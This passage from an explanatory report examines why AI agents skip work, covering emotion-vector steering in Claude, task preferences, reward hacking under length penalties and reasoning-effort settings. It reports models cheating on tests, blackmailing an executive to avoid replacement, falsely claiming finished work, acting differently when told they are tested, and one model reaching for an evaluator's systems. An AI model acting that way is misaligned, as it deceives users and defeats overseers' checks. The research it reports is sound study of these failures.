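The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text and removed the main patterns of variation in that activity from the vectors, to make them respond less to things unrelated to emotion.

A vector built this way might detect only certain words, so the researchers ran several checks. On a large collection of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The vector for "desperate" raised the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". In another test, the researchers varied only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector fell.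 The wording was almost identical, so the vectors must have been responding to the message's meaning.

Similar emotions also had similar vectors. The main axis of variation correlated with how pleasant people rate each emotion (0.81), and the second with how intense they rate it (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning might show the same pattern. The result is useful as a check on the method but isn't evidence of emotion.

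The researchers wrote test messages to separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's. In one, a user complains of having to write "yet another boring report" on quarterly sales, and Claude's reply begins, "I think boring reports are still worth doing well!" Across eight such messages, activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with activity just before Claude's reply (0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the emotional content of what Claude went on to write well (0.87). So Claude can represent a user's boredom without replying in a bored way.

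"Bored" appears to be one of the emotion words. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, repeated the extraction on a small cybersecurity model, also with 171 words, and their list includes "bored", "lazy", "listless" and "impatient". But a vector for "bored" only shows that the model represents the concept, as it must to write about bored people. Researchers test what a vector does by *steering*, which means adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activity while the model runs. Anthropic's main results on misbehaviour come from steering with "desperate" and "calm", so they don't show whether more "bored" activity would make an agent open fewer files.

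### Which tasks models choose

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect which tasks Claude prefers. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between each pair, in both orders, which gave 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

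On the usual Elo scale, the chance that one option beats another is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the first option's score minus the second's. The gap of 1,091 points between being trusted and formatting data means that Claude would choose the former about 99.8% of the time. It would also choose formatting data over the fraud about 99% of the time, so the low score for spreadsheets reflects strong competition more than aversion.

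Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered Claude while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The vectors therefore causally influence Claude's choices. But the "blissful" boost is only about a fifth of the gap between the scores for formatting data and being trusted.

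Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a larger effect with a vector for preference itself, derived from the Assistant's choices. Pushing one task up along this vector and the other down moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. This worked in all six personas they tested, so the personas seem to share some of the mechanism for choosing.

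In Anthropic's experiment, Claude only had to pick a letter, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to do the task they chose. The study tested tedium directly by letting each model choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

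Creative items usually take more words, so the researchers had to compare the tasks at equal length. For each model and task they fitted a curve,

P(chose shorter) = σ(a + b × log₂ T)

where T is the number of tokens in the shorter version and σ converts any number into a probability. They averaged each curve over the lengths the model had produced and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A positive gap means that the model avoids extra work more when the work is tedious.

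Most models showed such a gap, and it tended to be larger in more capable ones. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the gap and general capability was 0.83. Among nine that don't, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call this "tedium aversion" and point out that a tendency to save tokens can't explain it, since that would apply equally to creative work. They also doubt that developers trained it in deliberately, because many customers want AI for tedious work.

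A model might prefer short versions of tedious tasks because it has learned to avoid errors, rather than because of anything like boredom. A list of 160 Roman numerals offers twice as many chances of a definite mistake as a list of 80, whereas a longer list of metaphors can hardly be wrong. Comparing tedious tasks of different difficulty would help to separate the two explanations.

The models were also free to choose the shorter version, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that chose 80 items over 160 would skip half of the 160 if a user asked for them all. When Wang and colleagues told the models they had free time and gave them web access, Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. This resembles the Yellowstone incident, but nobody had given the models other work to do, so it doesn't show that they would neglect an assigned task.

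### Whether stated motivation predicts effort

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The models tended to give high ratings to programming tasks and lower ratings to repetitive or exhausting ones, such as counting from one to a billion. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. The models then did the tasks, and another model judged the results. Stated motivation correlated at 0.37 with the completeness of the work, 0.31 with apparent effort and 0.18 with length.

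Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation. But the correlations are modest and could result from the mix of tasks. No model can count to a billion in one reply, for example, so its response will score low on completeness whatever its attitude to the task. A stronger test would compare a model's ratings and work on tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

Their experiments with added sentences avoid this problem because the task stays the same. Telling a model that a task was meaningless lowered both its stated motivation and the effort it put in. Sentences meant to motivate it raised its motivation ratings but had mixed effects on its work.

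In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes involving animals, countries, religions or policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of new choices on average, so the preferences were highly consistent. But when the researchers used these preferences as incentives for better work, they found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. A model's consistent preferences therefore may not affect how hard it works.

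### Pressure and shortcuts in coding

The best evidence that emotion vectors affect the quality of work comes from another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues. They gave Claude programming tasks in which no proper solution could pass all the tests. Claude could pass only by reward hacking, which here meant writing code that satisfied the tests without solving the problem.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a task in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first program was correct but too slow. After more failures, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. Activity along the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating and fell once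 the tests passed.

This pattern alone could mean that the vector merely reflects what is happening in the text, so the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. As they strengthened the "desperate" vector, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate. Since the tasks were the same throughout, the added vectors must have caused the change.

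They found something similar when an early version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72% when the researchers steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Other emotions had less simple effects. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage.

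The coding result matters more for getting thorough work, because it suggests that repeated failure can activate a pattern that makes a model more likely to accept a fake solution. Anthropic also saw "desperate" activity rise in a long coding session when Claude detected that it was using up its token budget, and an agent in that situation might well cut its work short. But the steering experiment used impossible tasks, where the only alternative to cheating was to fail, so it did not test whether "desperate" activity makes a model skip files it could easily read.

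### How far the findings extend

Sofroniew and colleagues studied a single model. Other researchers have since extracted similar vectors from three open models that process both text and images (*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, 2026). In one of them, the "anger" vector extracted from stories raises the probability of words such as "angrily" and "merciless". This supports the claim that models represent emotion concepts, but it doesn't show that the vectors affect every model's work in the same way.

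When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues steered their cybersecurity model on hacking exercises, adding the "calm", "serene" or "desperate" vector raised its score by about two percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Subtracting "calm" at one layer cut the score by 71%, but strong enough steering can damage a model's work whatever emotion the vector represents. The exercises also differ from Anthropic's coding test, which counted cheating rather than rewarding success.

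Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they represent the characters' emotions. The researchers found no evidence that the Assistant has an emotional state that persists in its neural activity, although the model could keep track of one by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

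A person's boredom can build up over an hour even if nobody mentions it. If a model has no persistent state like this, any boredom that builds up over a long task, such as one with 80 files, has to come from the text in its context and the activity associated with that text. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, but each new reply followed a growing record of failures and apologies, which could have produced the increase without any lasting mood.

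### What the expressions show

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They say this does not imply that the model has subjective experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media still accused Anthropic of equating technical functions with human experience. Anthropic answers that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects, and that avoiding the word would make those effects harder to notice.

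Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, think that even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Claude has. In their view, an emotion can exist without a body or conscious feeling, but it must interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how the whole system responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act. They accept that Claude partly meets the first requirement but see no evidence that it meets the second, and conclude that it has learned to represent emotional concepts.

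They also argue that one consistent vector per emotion is unlike the human brain, where the same emotion can produce different activity on different occasions. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the researchers obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, and an average is a single direction however much the individual cases vary.

Their point about reorganisation is harder to answer. Steering does change how often a model cheats, but many kinds of internal change could do that. Goldenberg and Gross say that a model's computation has a fixed structure and that its attention does not narrow. The structure is fixed, but which earlier tokens a model draws on depends on its current activity. Researchers could therefore test whether "desperate" steering makes a model use less of its context. If it did, that would be close to the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

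Others leave open whether models experience anything. Soligo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether expressions of distress reflect coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or statistical patterns learned from human text. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a tendency to choose and take no position on experience. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally, but thinks it is increasingly important to investigate.

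Some developers act on that uncertainty. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations as a welfare measure, apparently meant as a last resort. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could also end conversations, but not for its own welfare, and users complained that it did so too often. A model that leaves a conversation may be following a rule about difficult users, which is another reason not to infer a feeling from behaviour alone.

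These positions are all compatible with the finding that adding a certain vector makes Claude cheat more. They differ on what to call the vector and on whether Claude experiences anything when it is active, but neither question affects how thoroughly an agent works.

### Whether a model can explain why it stopped

Suppose an agent stops after 11 files and explains that the rest looked repetitive. The model writes this explanation after stopping. It may reflect the real cause, since a model can draw on its internal activity at earlier tokens, but it may also just imitate the reasons people give for stopping.

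Anthropic's steering experiments are an unusually good test of whether a model's reasoning reveals the causes of its behavior, because the researchers knew what had caused the extra cheating. When they reduced "calm", the cause was fairly visible in Claude's reasoning, which included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases Claude's reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion. This shows that a calm, sensible account can leave out something that strongly affected the outcome. It doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong, because an artificial push may be harder for a model to report than a cause that arises naturally.

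When Nahum and colleagues asked the same model twice how motivated it was, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. The answers were therefore not random, but a model could give the same wrong answer every time. Instructions can also change how a model presents itself. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numerical self-reports, includes a prompt that tells the model to be a "bored assistant", keep its replies minimal and show little curiosity. A model that replied briefly to that prompt would be following instructions, even if it also said it was bored.

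Training and context can affect these reports too. The essay *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%. Its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after it read a draft of its own system card and other internal documents. The shift shows how much such answers depend on what the model has just read, though changing an estimate in light of new information can be reasonable.

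An agent's explanation for stopping is more useful when it refers to something outside the model, such as a missing file or an exhausted token budget, because the user can check it against the log. Users can't confirm from a log that the agent was bored, but researchers could still test whether monotony affects its work. They could give it two sets of 80 files of equal length and difficulty, one repetitive and one varied, and count how many it opens in each.

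## How training rewards can teach a model to do less

A model learns shortcuts from human text, but how often it takes them depends largely on post-training. Much of post-training is now *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader can be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests.

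A training score only approximates what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two examples: developers use user ratings to measure helpful conversation and passed tests to measure working code. Training strengthens behaviour that raises the score, even if it doesn't serve the developer's purpose. This is how reward hacking arises. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter it as they use reinforcement learning to train models for complex work such as software development.

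A model can hack its reward without intending to cheat. Rogero cites models that were trained to identify pneumonia in chest X-rays but learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Similarly, a model that leaves out part of a task can earn a high score if the grader doesn't notice the omission.

### Pressure towards length, then against it

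Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon who works on agents, told Nolan that human reviewers tended to prefer long answers, which look more thorough, so models learned to keep writing. But long answers cost more to produce and raise users' bills, so developers began to reward concision. Singhal says that when developers reward it too much, models quietly do less than users ask.

Yoshua Bengio similarly told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, "for obvious economic reasons", and that this implicit goal can conflict with the user's instructions. Neither he nor Singhal gave measurements, but published experiments support parts of what they said.

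In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty gave rapidly longer answers as training went on, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The researchers call this reward hacking. With a penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without one. A training score can therefore reward length itself, although this experiment didn't test human reviewers.

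Penalizing long answers can also go too far. In *DLER* (2025), the simplest penalty gave zero to any answer that ran past a cut-off. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and on many problems all 16 ran over. The model couldn't learn from those problems because no attempt scored better than the others, so it learned mainly from easier ones with short solutions. Its answers levelled off at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. When the researchers changed which problems they trained on, the model made better use of the permitted length.

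A short answer can still be complete, so this result doesn't show that the model left anything out. Direct evidence that length penalties reduce coverage is scarce. The closest real case is the April 2026 audit of Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, examined nearly 7,000 sessions and concluded that the tool was ending its reasoning early and choosing the easiest or fastest actions over the best ones. Anthropic's attempt to make the model more concise was only one of the causes the company named, and it may not have involved a training reward. The case fits Singhal's warning about concision but doesn't show that a length penalty caused the behavior.

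### A worked example

The simplest way to include cost in training is to subtract a small amount for every token:

R = score − λ × tokens

Here R is the reward and λ (lambda) is the price of one token. Suppose that an agent has to review 80 files, that each file costs 5,000 tokens to read, and that λ is 0.0000005. The score is 1 if the grader accepts the agent's report and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that reads every file uses 400,000 tokens and earns

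1 − 0.0000005 × 400,000 = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

An agent that reads 11 files uses 55,000 tokens, which costs it only 0.0275. It then reports that it has reviewed all 80. If the grader catches this with probability p, the agent's average reward is

(1 − p) × 1 − 0.0275 = 0.9725 − p

Skipping pays when this is more than 0.80, so it pays whenever p is below 0.1725, or about 17%.

That threshold equals the penalty on the 345,000 tokens that the agent saved. Halving λ would halve it, to just under 9%. With no penalty, the thorough agent would earn more as long as there was any chance of catching the agent that skipped work. If there was no chance, both would earn the same, and training would not favour the thorough one.

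The penalty therefore encourages skipping only if the grader misses some skipped work. If the grader caught every case, the model that skips work would earn −0.0275, and the penalty would only discourage wasted tokens.

Some of the model's attempts in training will happen to skip files. If the grader catches one in ten of these attempts, they earn 0.8725 on average, compared with 0.80 for full work, so training makes skipping more common. This can happen without the model calculating these averages or aiming to save effort.

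For simplicity, the example lets the agent read either 11 files or all 80. If the grader were equally likely to catch the agent no matter how little it read, reading nothing would earn an even higher average reward than reading 11 files. In practice, a report with no specific findings would probably look suspicious, so reading a few files and describing them in detail can earn more reward than reading none.

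### What real penalties count

Penalties used in practice count different things, which affects whether they discourage reading. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes one of the broadest penalties. This penalty counts tool calls, turns, and the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, final message and tool outputs. Opening a file therefore increases the penalty in several ways.

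Composer's penalty also rises more slowly as the total grows, because the developers wanted quick solutions to easy requests and longer thinking on hard ones. This reduces the gain from skipping the later part of a long task. Suppose the penalty in the worked example followed a square-root curve and still came to 0.20 for all 80 files. The penalty for the first 11 files would be 0.074, so skipping the rest would save only 0.126, and the threshold would fall from about 17% to about 13%.

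Some of the savings such a penalty encourages are harmless. Composer learned to make several tool calls at once, which saves turns without leaving anything out. Its developers also penalise it for leaving its own to-do items unfinished. This discourages one kind of incomplete work, though a model could also avoid the penalty by writing a shorter list.

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) uses a narrower penalty, which applies to the length of each response a coding agent writes and reaches its maximum when a response exceeds 2,048 tokens. The penalties for length and tool errors are capped, so they can lower a turn's training signal by at most 0.25, while code that passes all the tests earns a reward of 1. An agent could open 80 files in 80 short turns and incur little or no penalty, so the length penalty should discourage long-winded turns much more than it discourages reading files.

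*FrogNano* (2026) penalises only successful runs that exceed a token allowance, and it doesn't count the text that tools return. A long search that fails therefore gets no extra penalty. But if the grader accepts a false report as a success, an agent that read less can still get a higher reward.

Penalties on tool use carry another risk. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether rather than to learn when they help. An agent that avoids its file reader, for example, will leave files unread. A model probably learns this avoidance because it uses tools badly at first, so each call incurs a penalty and rarely improves its score.

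The two pressures that Singhal describes can affect different parts of the work, so they don't necessarily cancel out. A reviewer who likes long answers sees the final report, but the work before it uses most of the tokens. In the worked example, the penalty for adding 2,000 tokens to the report would be only 0.001, compared with 0.1725 for reading the other 69 files. Training could therefore favour a long report based on little reading, which is roughly what Russell's user received.

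### Why a false report can score better than an honest one

Suppose the agent in the example has stopped after 11 files and now has to write its report. If the grader gives partial credit for an honest report, 11 files out of 80 earn 0.1375, or 0.11 after the token penalty. A false report that it reviewed all 80 earns 0.9725 − p on average, where p is the probability that the grader catches the lie. Lying therefore earns a higher reward on average unless the grader catches it more than about 86% of the time.

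The incentive to hide skipped work is therefore much stronger than the incentive to skip it. Removing the length penalty would not change the incentive to hide skipped work or the 86% threshold, because the two reports use about the same number of tokens.

A grader that sees only the final report is unlikely to catch 86% of false claims. It may notice contradictions or vague findings, but it needs the agent's log to check a claim like "I reviewed all 80 files."

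Even a full log may not be enough for a grader used in training to tell that a model has neglected to do something. The research organisation Transluce had the same problem in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for which it used a model to judge transcripts of 8,600 real coding sessions. It measured "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound better, more complete or better checked than the evidence supports. But it chose not to measure laziness, because neglect was hard to prove.

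Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of work reports. Transluce's figure is much lower partly because it counted a case as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent used a broken tool to ask the user 16 questions, and every answer came back empty. The agent recorded a specific choice for each question and presented the list as the user's decisions. The user replied that they had never seen any questions.

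Impossible tasks create an even stronger incentive to lie. If only finished work earns credit, a model that admits it couldn't do the task scores zero, while a false claim of success scores higher on average as long as the grader sometimes accepts it.

Codex's false claims about very hard or impossible tasks fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) doesn't give their cause, but the company's main remedy was to change the training. OpenAI created tasks with unexpected problems, such as missing files or a different project from the one the user described. It penalised Codex for results that didn't match its actions, and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limitations and uncertainty.

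On an artificial set of such tasks, the share of runs in which Codex correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%. Rewards can therefore greatly affect how honestly a model reports failure. But the test tasks had the same kinds of problem as the training tasks and didn't include work that was possible but long. An agent that has learned to report a missing file might still not admit that it never opened a file that was there.

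### Shortcuts on hard and impossible tasks

Harder tasks make shortcuts relatively more rewarding because honest work is less likely to succeed. Suppose that reading all 80 files leads to an acceptable report only half the time. Full work would then earn an average reward of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. A false report that was as convincing as before would earn more unless the grader caught it more than about 67% of the time.

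Rogero's review supports this prediction. It finds that models that don't reward hack on standard tasks may do so on harder versions. It also gives several reward hacking rates from 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software problems. The reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts.

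Tasks that ask a model to make code run faster produce similar results. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* used GPT-5 to judge each solution several times and took the majority vote. On average, this method classified 30% of a model's solutions as reward hacks. The benchmark's correctness tests caught many of these, but they can't detect every program that gives the right answers without doing the work properly.

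These percentages don't show how often models cheat in everyday use, because researchers often choose tasks that are difficult or have weak graders. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* makes a similar point from experience. It describes often giving models tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and suggests that this makes problems such as overselling more common and more visible.

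*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks at cybersecurity tasks instead of ordinary programming. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the task's rules or went outside its permitted scope. Every model tested cheated in some runs. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training have a substantial effect.

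A model can work very hard to get a high score in the wrong way. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. That must have taken far more work than admitting failure, so it doesn't fit Bengio's description of reward hacking as taking "the path of least resistance".

Rogero describes more direct evidence that training can make a model favour the grader over the user. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grader preferred. They then tested it on cases where these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is only one model, but the result is what we would expect if training rewards the score rather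 than the user's purpose.

Measured rates of shortcuts may mislead because models can behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 it was being tested cut its rate of shortcuts on a task from 34% to 7%.

A model with a low rate of cheating may still misreport its work. According to peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is developing, in which tasks contain tempting shortcuts. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions also gave different numbers from the ones in its code, which misrepresented what the solutions did. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, by moving work outside the part of the program that the test measured.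 The tentative conclusion is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model worked hard on the problem. If developers include tempting shortcuts in some training tasks and reward the model for not using them, whether or not it solves the problem, the model could learn that a weak but honest attempt is enough when a shortcut is present. A benchmark that counts only cheating would still give it a good score. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by giving a model the same hard problems with and without a shortcut, then comparing how long it works and how many it solves by the intended method.

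## How much computation a model spends, and who decides

Training shapes a model's habits, but how much work the model does on a request also depends on a setting that the user or the company behind the harness chooses. Even at a given setting, the amount of work varies with how much the model reasons. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the setting in Claude Code, and users soon reported that the model seemed less intelligent, with some calling it lazy.

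### Why reasoning before an answer helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation for a problem, as well as somewhere to keep partial results. If it has to answer 47 × 86 straight away, it must get the whole product right in the few tokens of the answer. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, each line is easier to predict, and it can use both results to predict the sum, 4,042.

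Developers now train models to do this before they answer. OpenAI says in its current guide to reasoning models that the models use "reasoning tokens" to break down a request and consider several approaches. A single problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. OpenAI's users can't read the tokens but pay for them as output.

Agents can also reason between tool calls. After reading one file, an agent can work out which other files it needs to see. An agent that skips this step may start editing too early.

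Reasoning also counts towards the cap on a reply's length, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes any of its answer. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. When a response hits the cap, OpenAI's system marks it "incomplete" and gives the reason, so a developer can tell whether the model was cut off or stopped by itself.

### What an effort setting changes

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that makes a model do more or less work on a request. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max". OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though many of its models support only some of them. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes Gemini 3's levels as relative guidelines, so the levels are not token budgets.

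On Claude, the effort setting affects everything the model writes, including tool calls, not just its reasoning. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer calls, combine several operations in one, and act without first explaining a plan. Like a penalty on tool calls in training, this can be harmless or can reduce coverage, depending on the task. In its guide, Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts at low effort. The guide doesn't give rates.

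A reader may not notice from a reply that the model was on low effort. According to Anthropic, lowering the effort level doesn't reliably shorten replies from Claude Opus 5, and changing it barely affects the length of replies from Claude Fable 5.2. An agent on low effort can therefore do less work and still write as long a report as it would on high effort.

The developer decides during calibration how much work each level involves. The company behind the harness picks a default level, which the harness sends with each request. Users can usually override it, but few do, so in practice the company chooses for most of them. When Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, it added a notice at start-up and a menu for changing the level, but most users stayed on the new default.

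### How a model sets its own amount of reasoning

Current models also adjust their reasoning within a level. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, whatever the setting. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude assesses the complexity of each request and reasons when this is likely to improve the answer. Even at the two highest levels, Claude can skip reasoning when a request only involves processing a tool's output.

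Anthropic's system writes the effort level into the prompt, which suggests that the model controls how much it reasons through ordinary token prediction. It presumably predicts either the start of a reasoning passage or the start of an answer, and later predicts where the reasoning should end. If so, it has to estimate how much reasoning a request needs before it has done any, and it may do none for a hard request that looks easy.

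Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) described what looks like such a failure in April 2026. A user had sent in transcripts in which Claude made up details, including a version number and a list of software packages. Effort was set to high on every request. Cherny found that the turns with invented details contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

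He suggested temporarily turning off adaptive reasoning so that every turn gets a fixed reasoning allowance. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results, so uneven reasoning was probably not the only problem. The five transcripts show that a high effort setting doesn't ensure that a model reasons where it needs to, but they all came from one user, so we can't tell from them how common the failure was.

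Anthropic adds that reasoning per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer. In an 80-file review, an agent may therefore reason less about the 60th file than about the sixth. This could be harmless if the agent has already learned what to look for from earlier files, but it could also mean that it checks later files less carefully.

### When more reasoning doesn't change the answer

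More reasoning is not always useful. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning comes after a model has settled on an answer. They let small open models finish reasoning, then cut that reasoning off after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker to make the model answer immediately.

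This produced a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all n sentences. The last change of answer comes at

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

No sentence after number t* + 1 changed the answer. Answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so the researchers also produced a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences.

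With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average. The researchers trained a simple detector to recognise from the model's internal activity when the answer had settled. Stopping the model at that point saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

The 32% is an average over very different tasks. In the smoothed series, reasoning changed the answer on about 77% of maths problems, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of choices between tools.

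The last 760 tokens were also not necessarily wasted. Checking a correct answer leaves it unchanged, just as padding would, and the model can't predict which checks will find an error. Datta and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on what perfect stopping could save.

Their tasks also have one short answer each, which a model can often guess from the question. In a file review, though, an agent can't know what is in a file it hasn't opened, however confident it is early on. The study supports cutting some reasoning about a settled answer, but not cutting how much an agent reads.

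Extra effort can also do harm. Anthropic warns that "max" can make Claude Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks, and that on most work it costs much more for a small gain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to test code thoroughly and may run broader tests than a small change requires.

One of the users who replied to Cherny offered a reason why long reasoning might go wrong. If each token has a probability p of being a wrong turn, the probability of at least one wrong turn in N tokens is

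1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.001 and N = 760, this is about 53%. Another user objected that current models can recover from a wrong turn. This is a good objection because the formula includes mistakes that the model later corrects. Longer reasoning helps if it corrects more mistakes than it adds.

### When models give up too early

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), researchers at Tencent studied how open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 fail on hard maths problems. The models often dropped a promising approach after a few steps and started another. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct line of thought.

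The wrong answers were also longer than the right ones, so these models wrote a great deal but explored each idea too little. When the researchers made the models less likely to write words that introduce a new approach, accuracy rose somewhat without any retraining. This suggests that switching caused some of the failures and wasn't only a symptom of hard problems.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, tested models on puzzles that can be made gradually larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles approached the size at which the models began to fail. Beyond that point, the models reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

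Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A full list of moves for a tall tower would not fit within the output limit, since fifteen discs need 32,767 moves. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models did well.

The reply explains the failed answers better than the shrinking reasoning. It could explain both if the models cut their reasoning short because the full list would be too long, which would resemble the "direct refusals" in *LIFEBench*. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. Their findings are compatible with those of Datta and colleagues, since a model can reason for too long on one request and too little on the next.

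### The Claude Code audit

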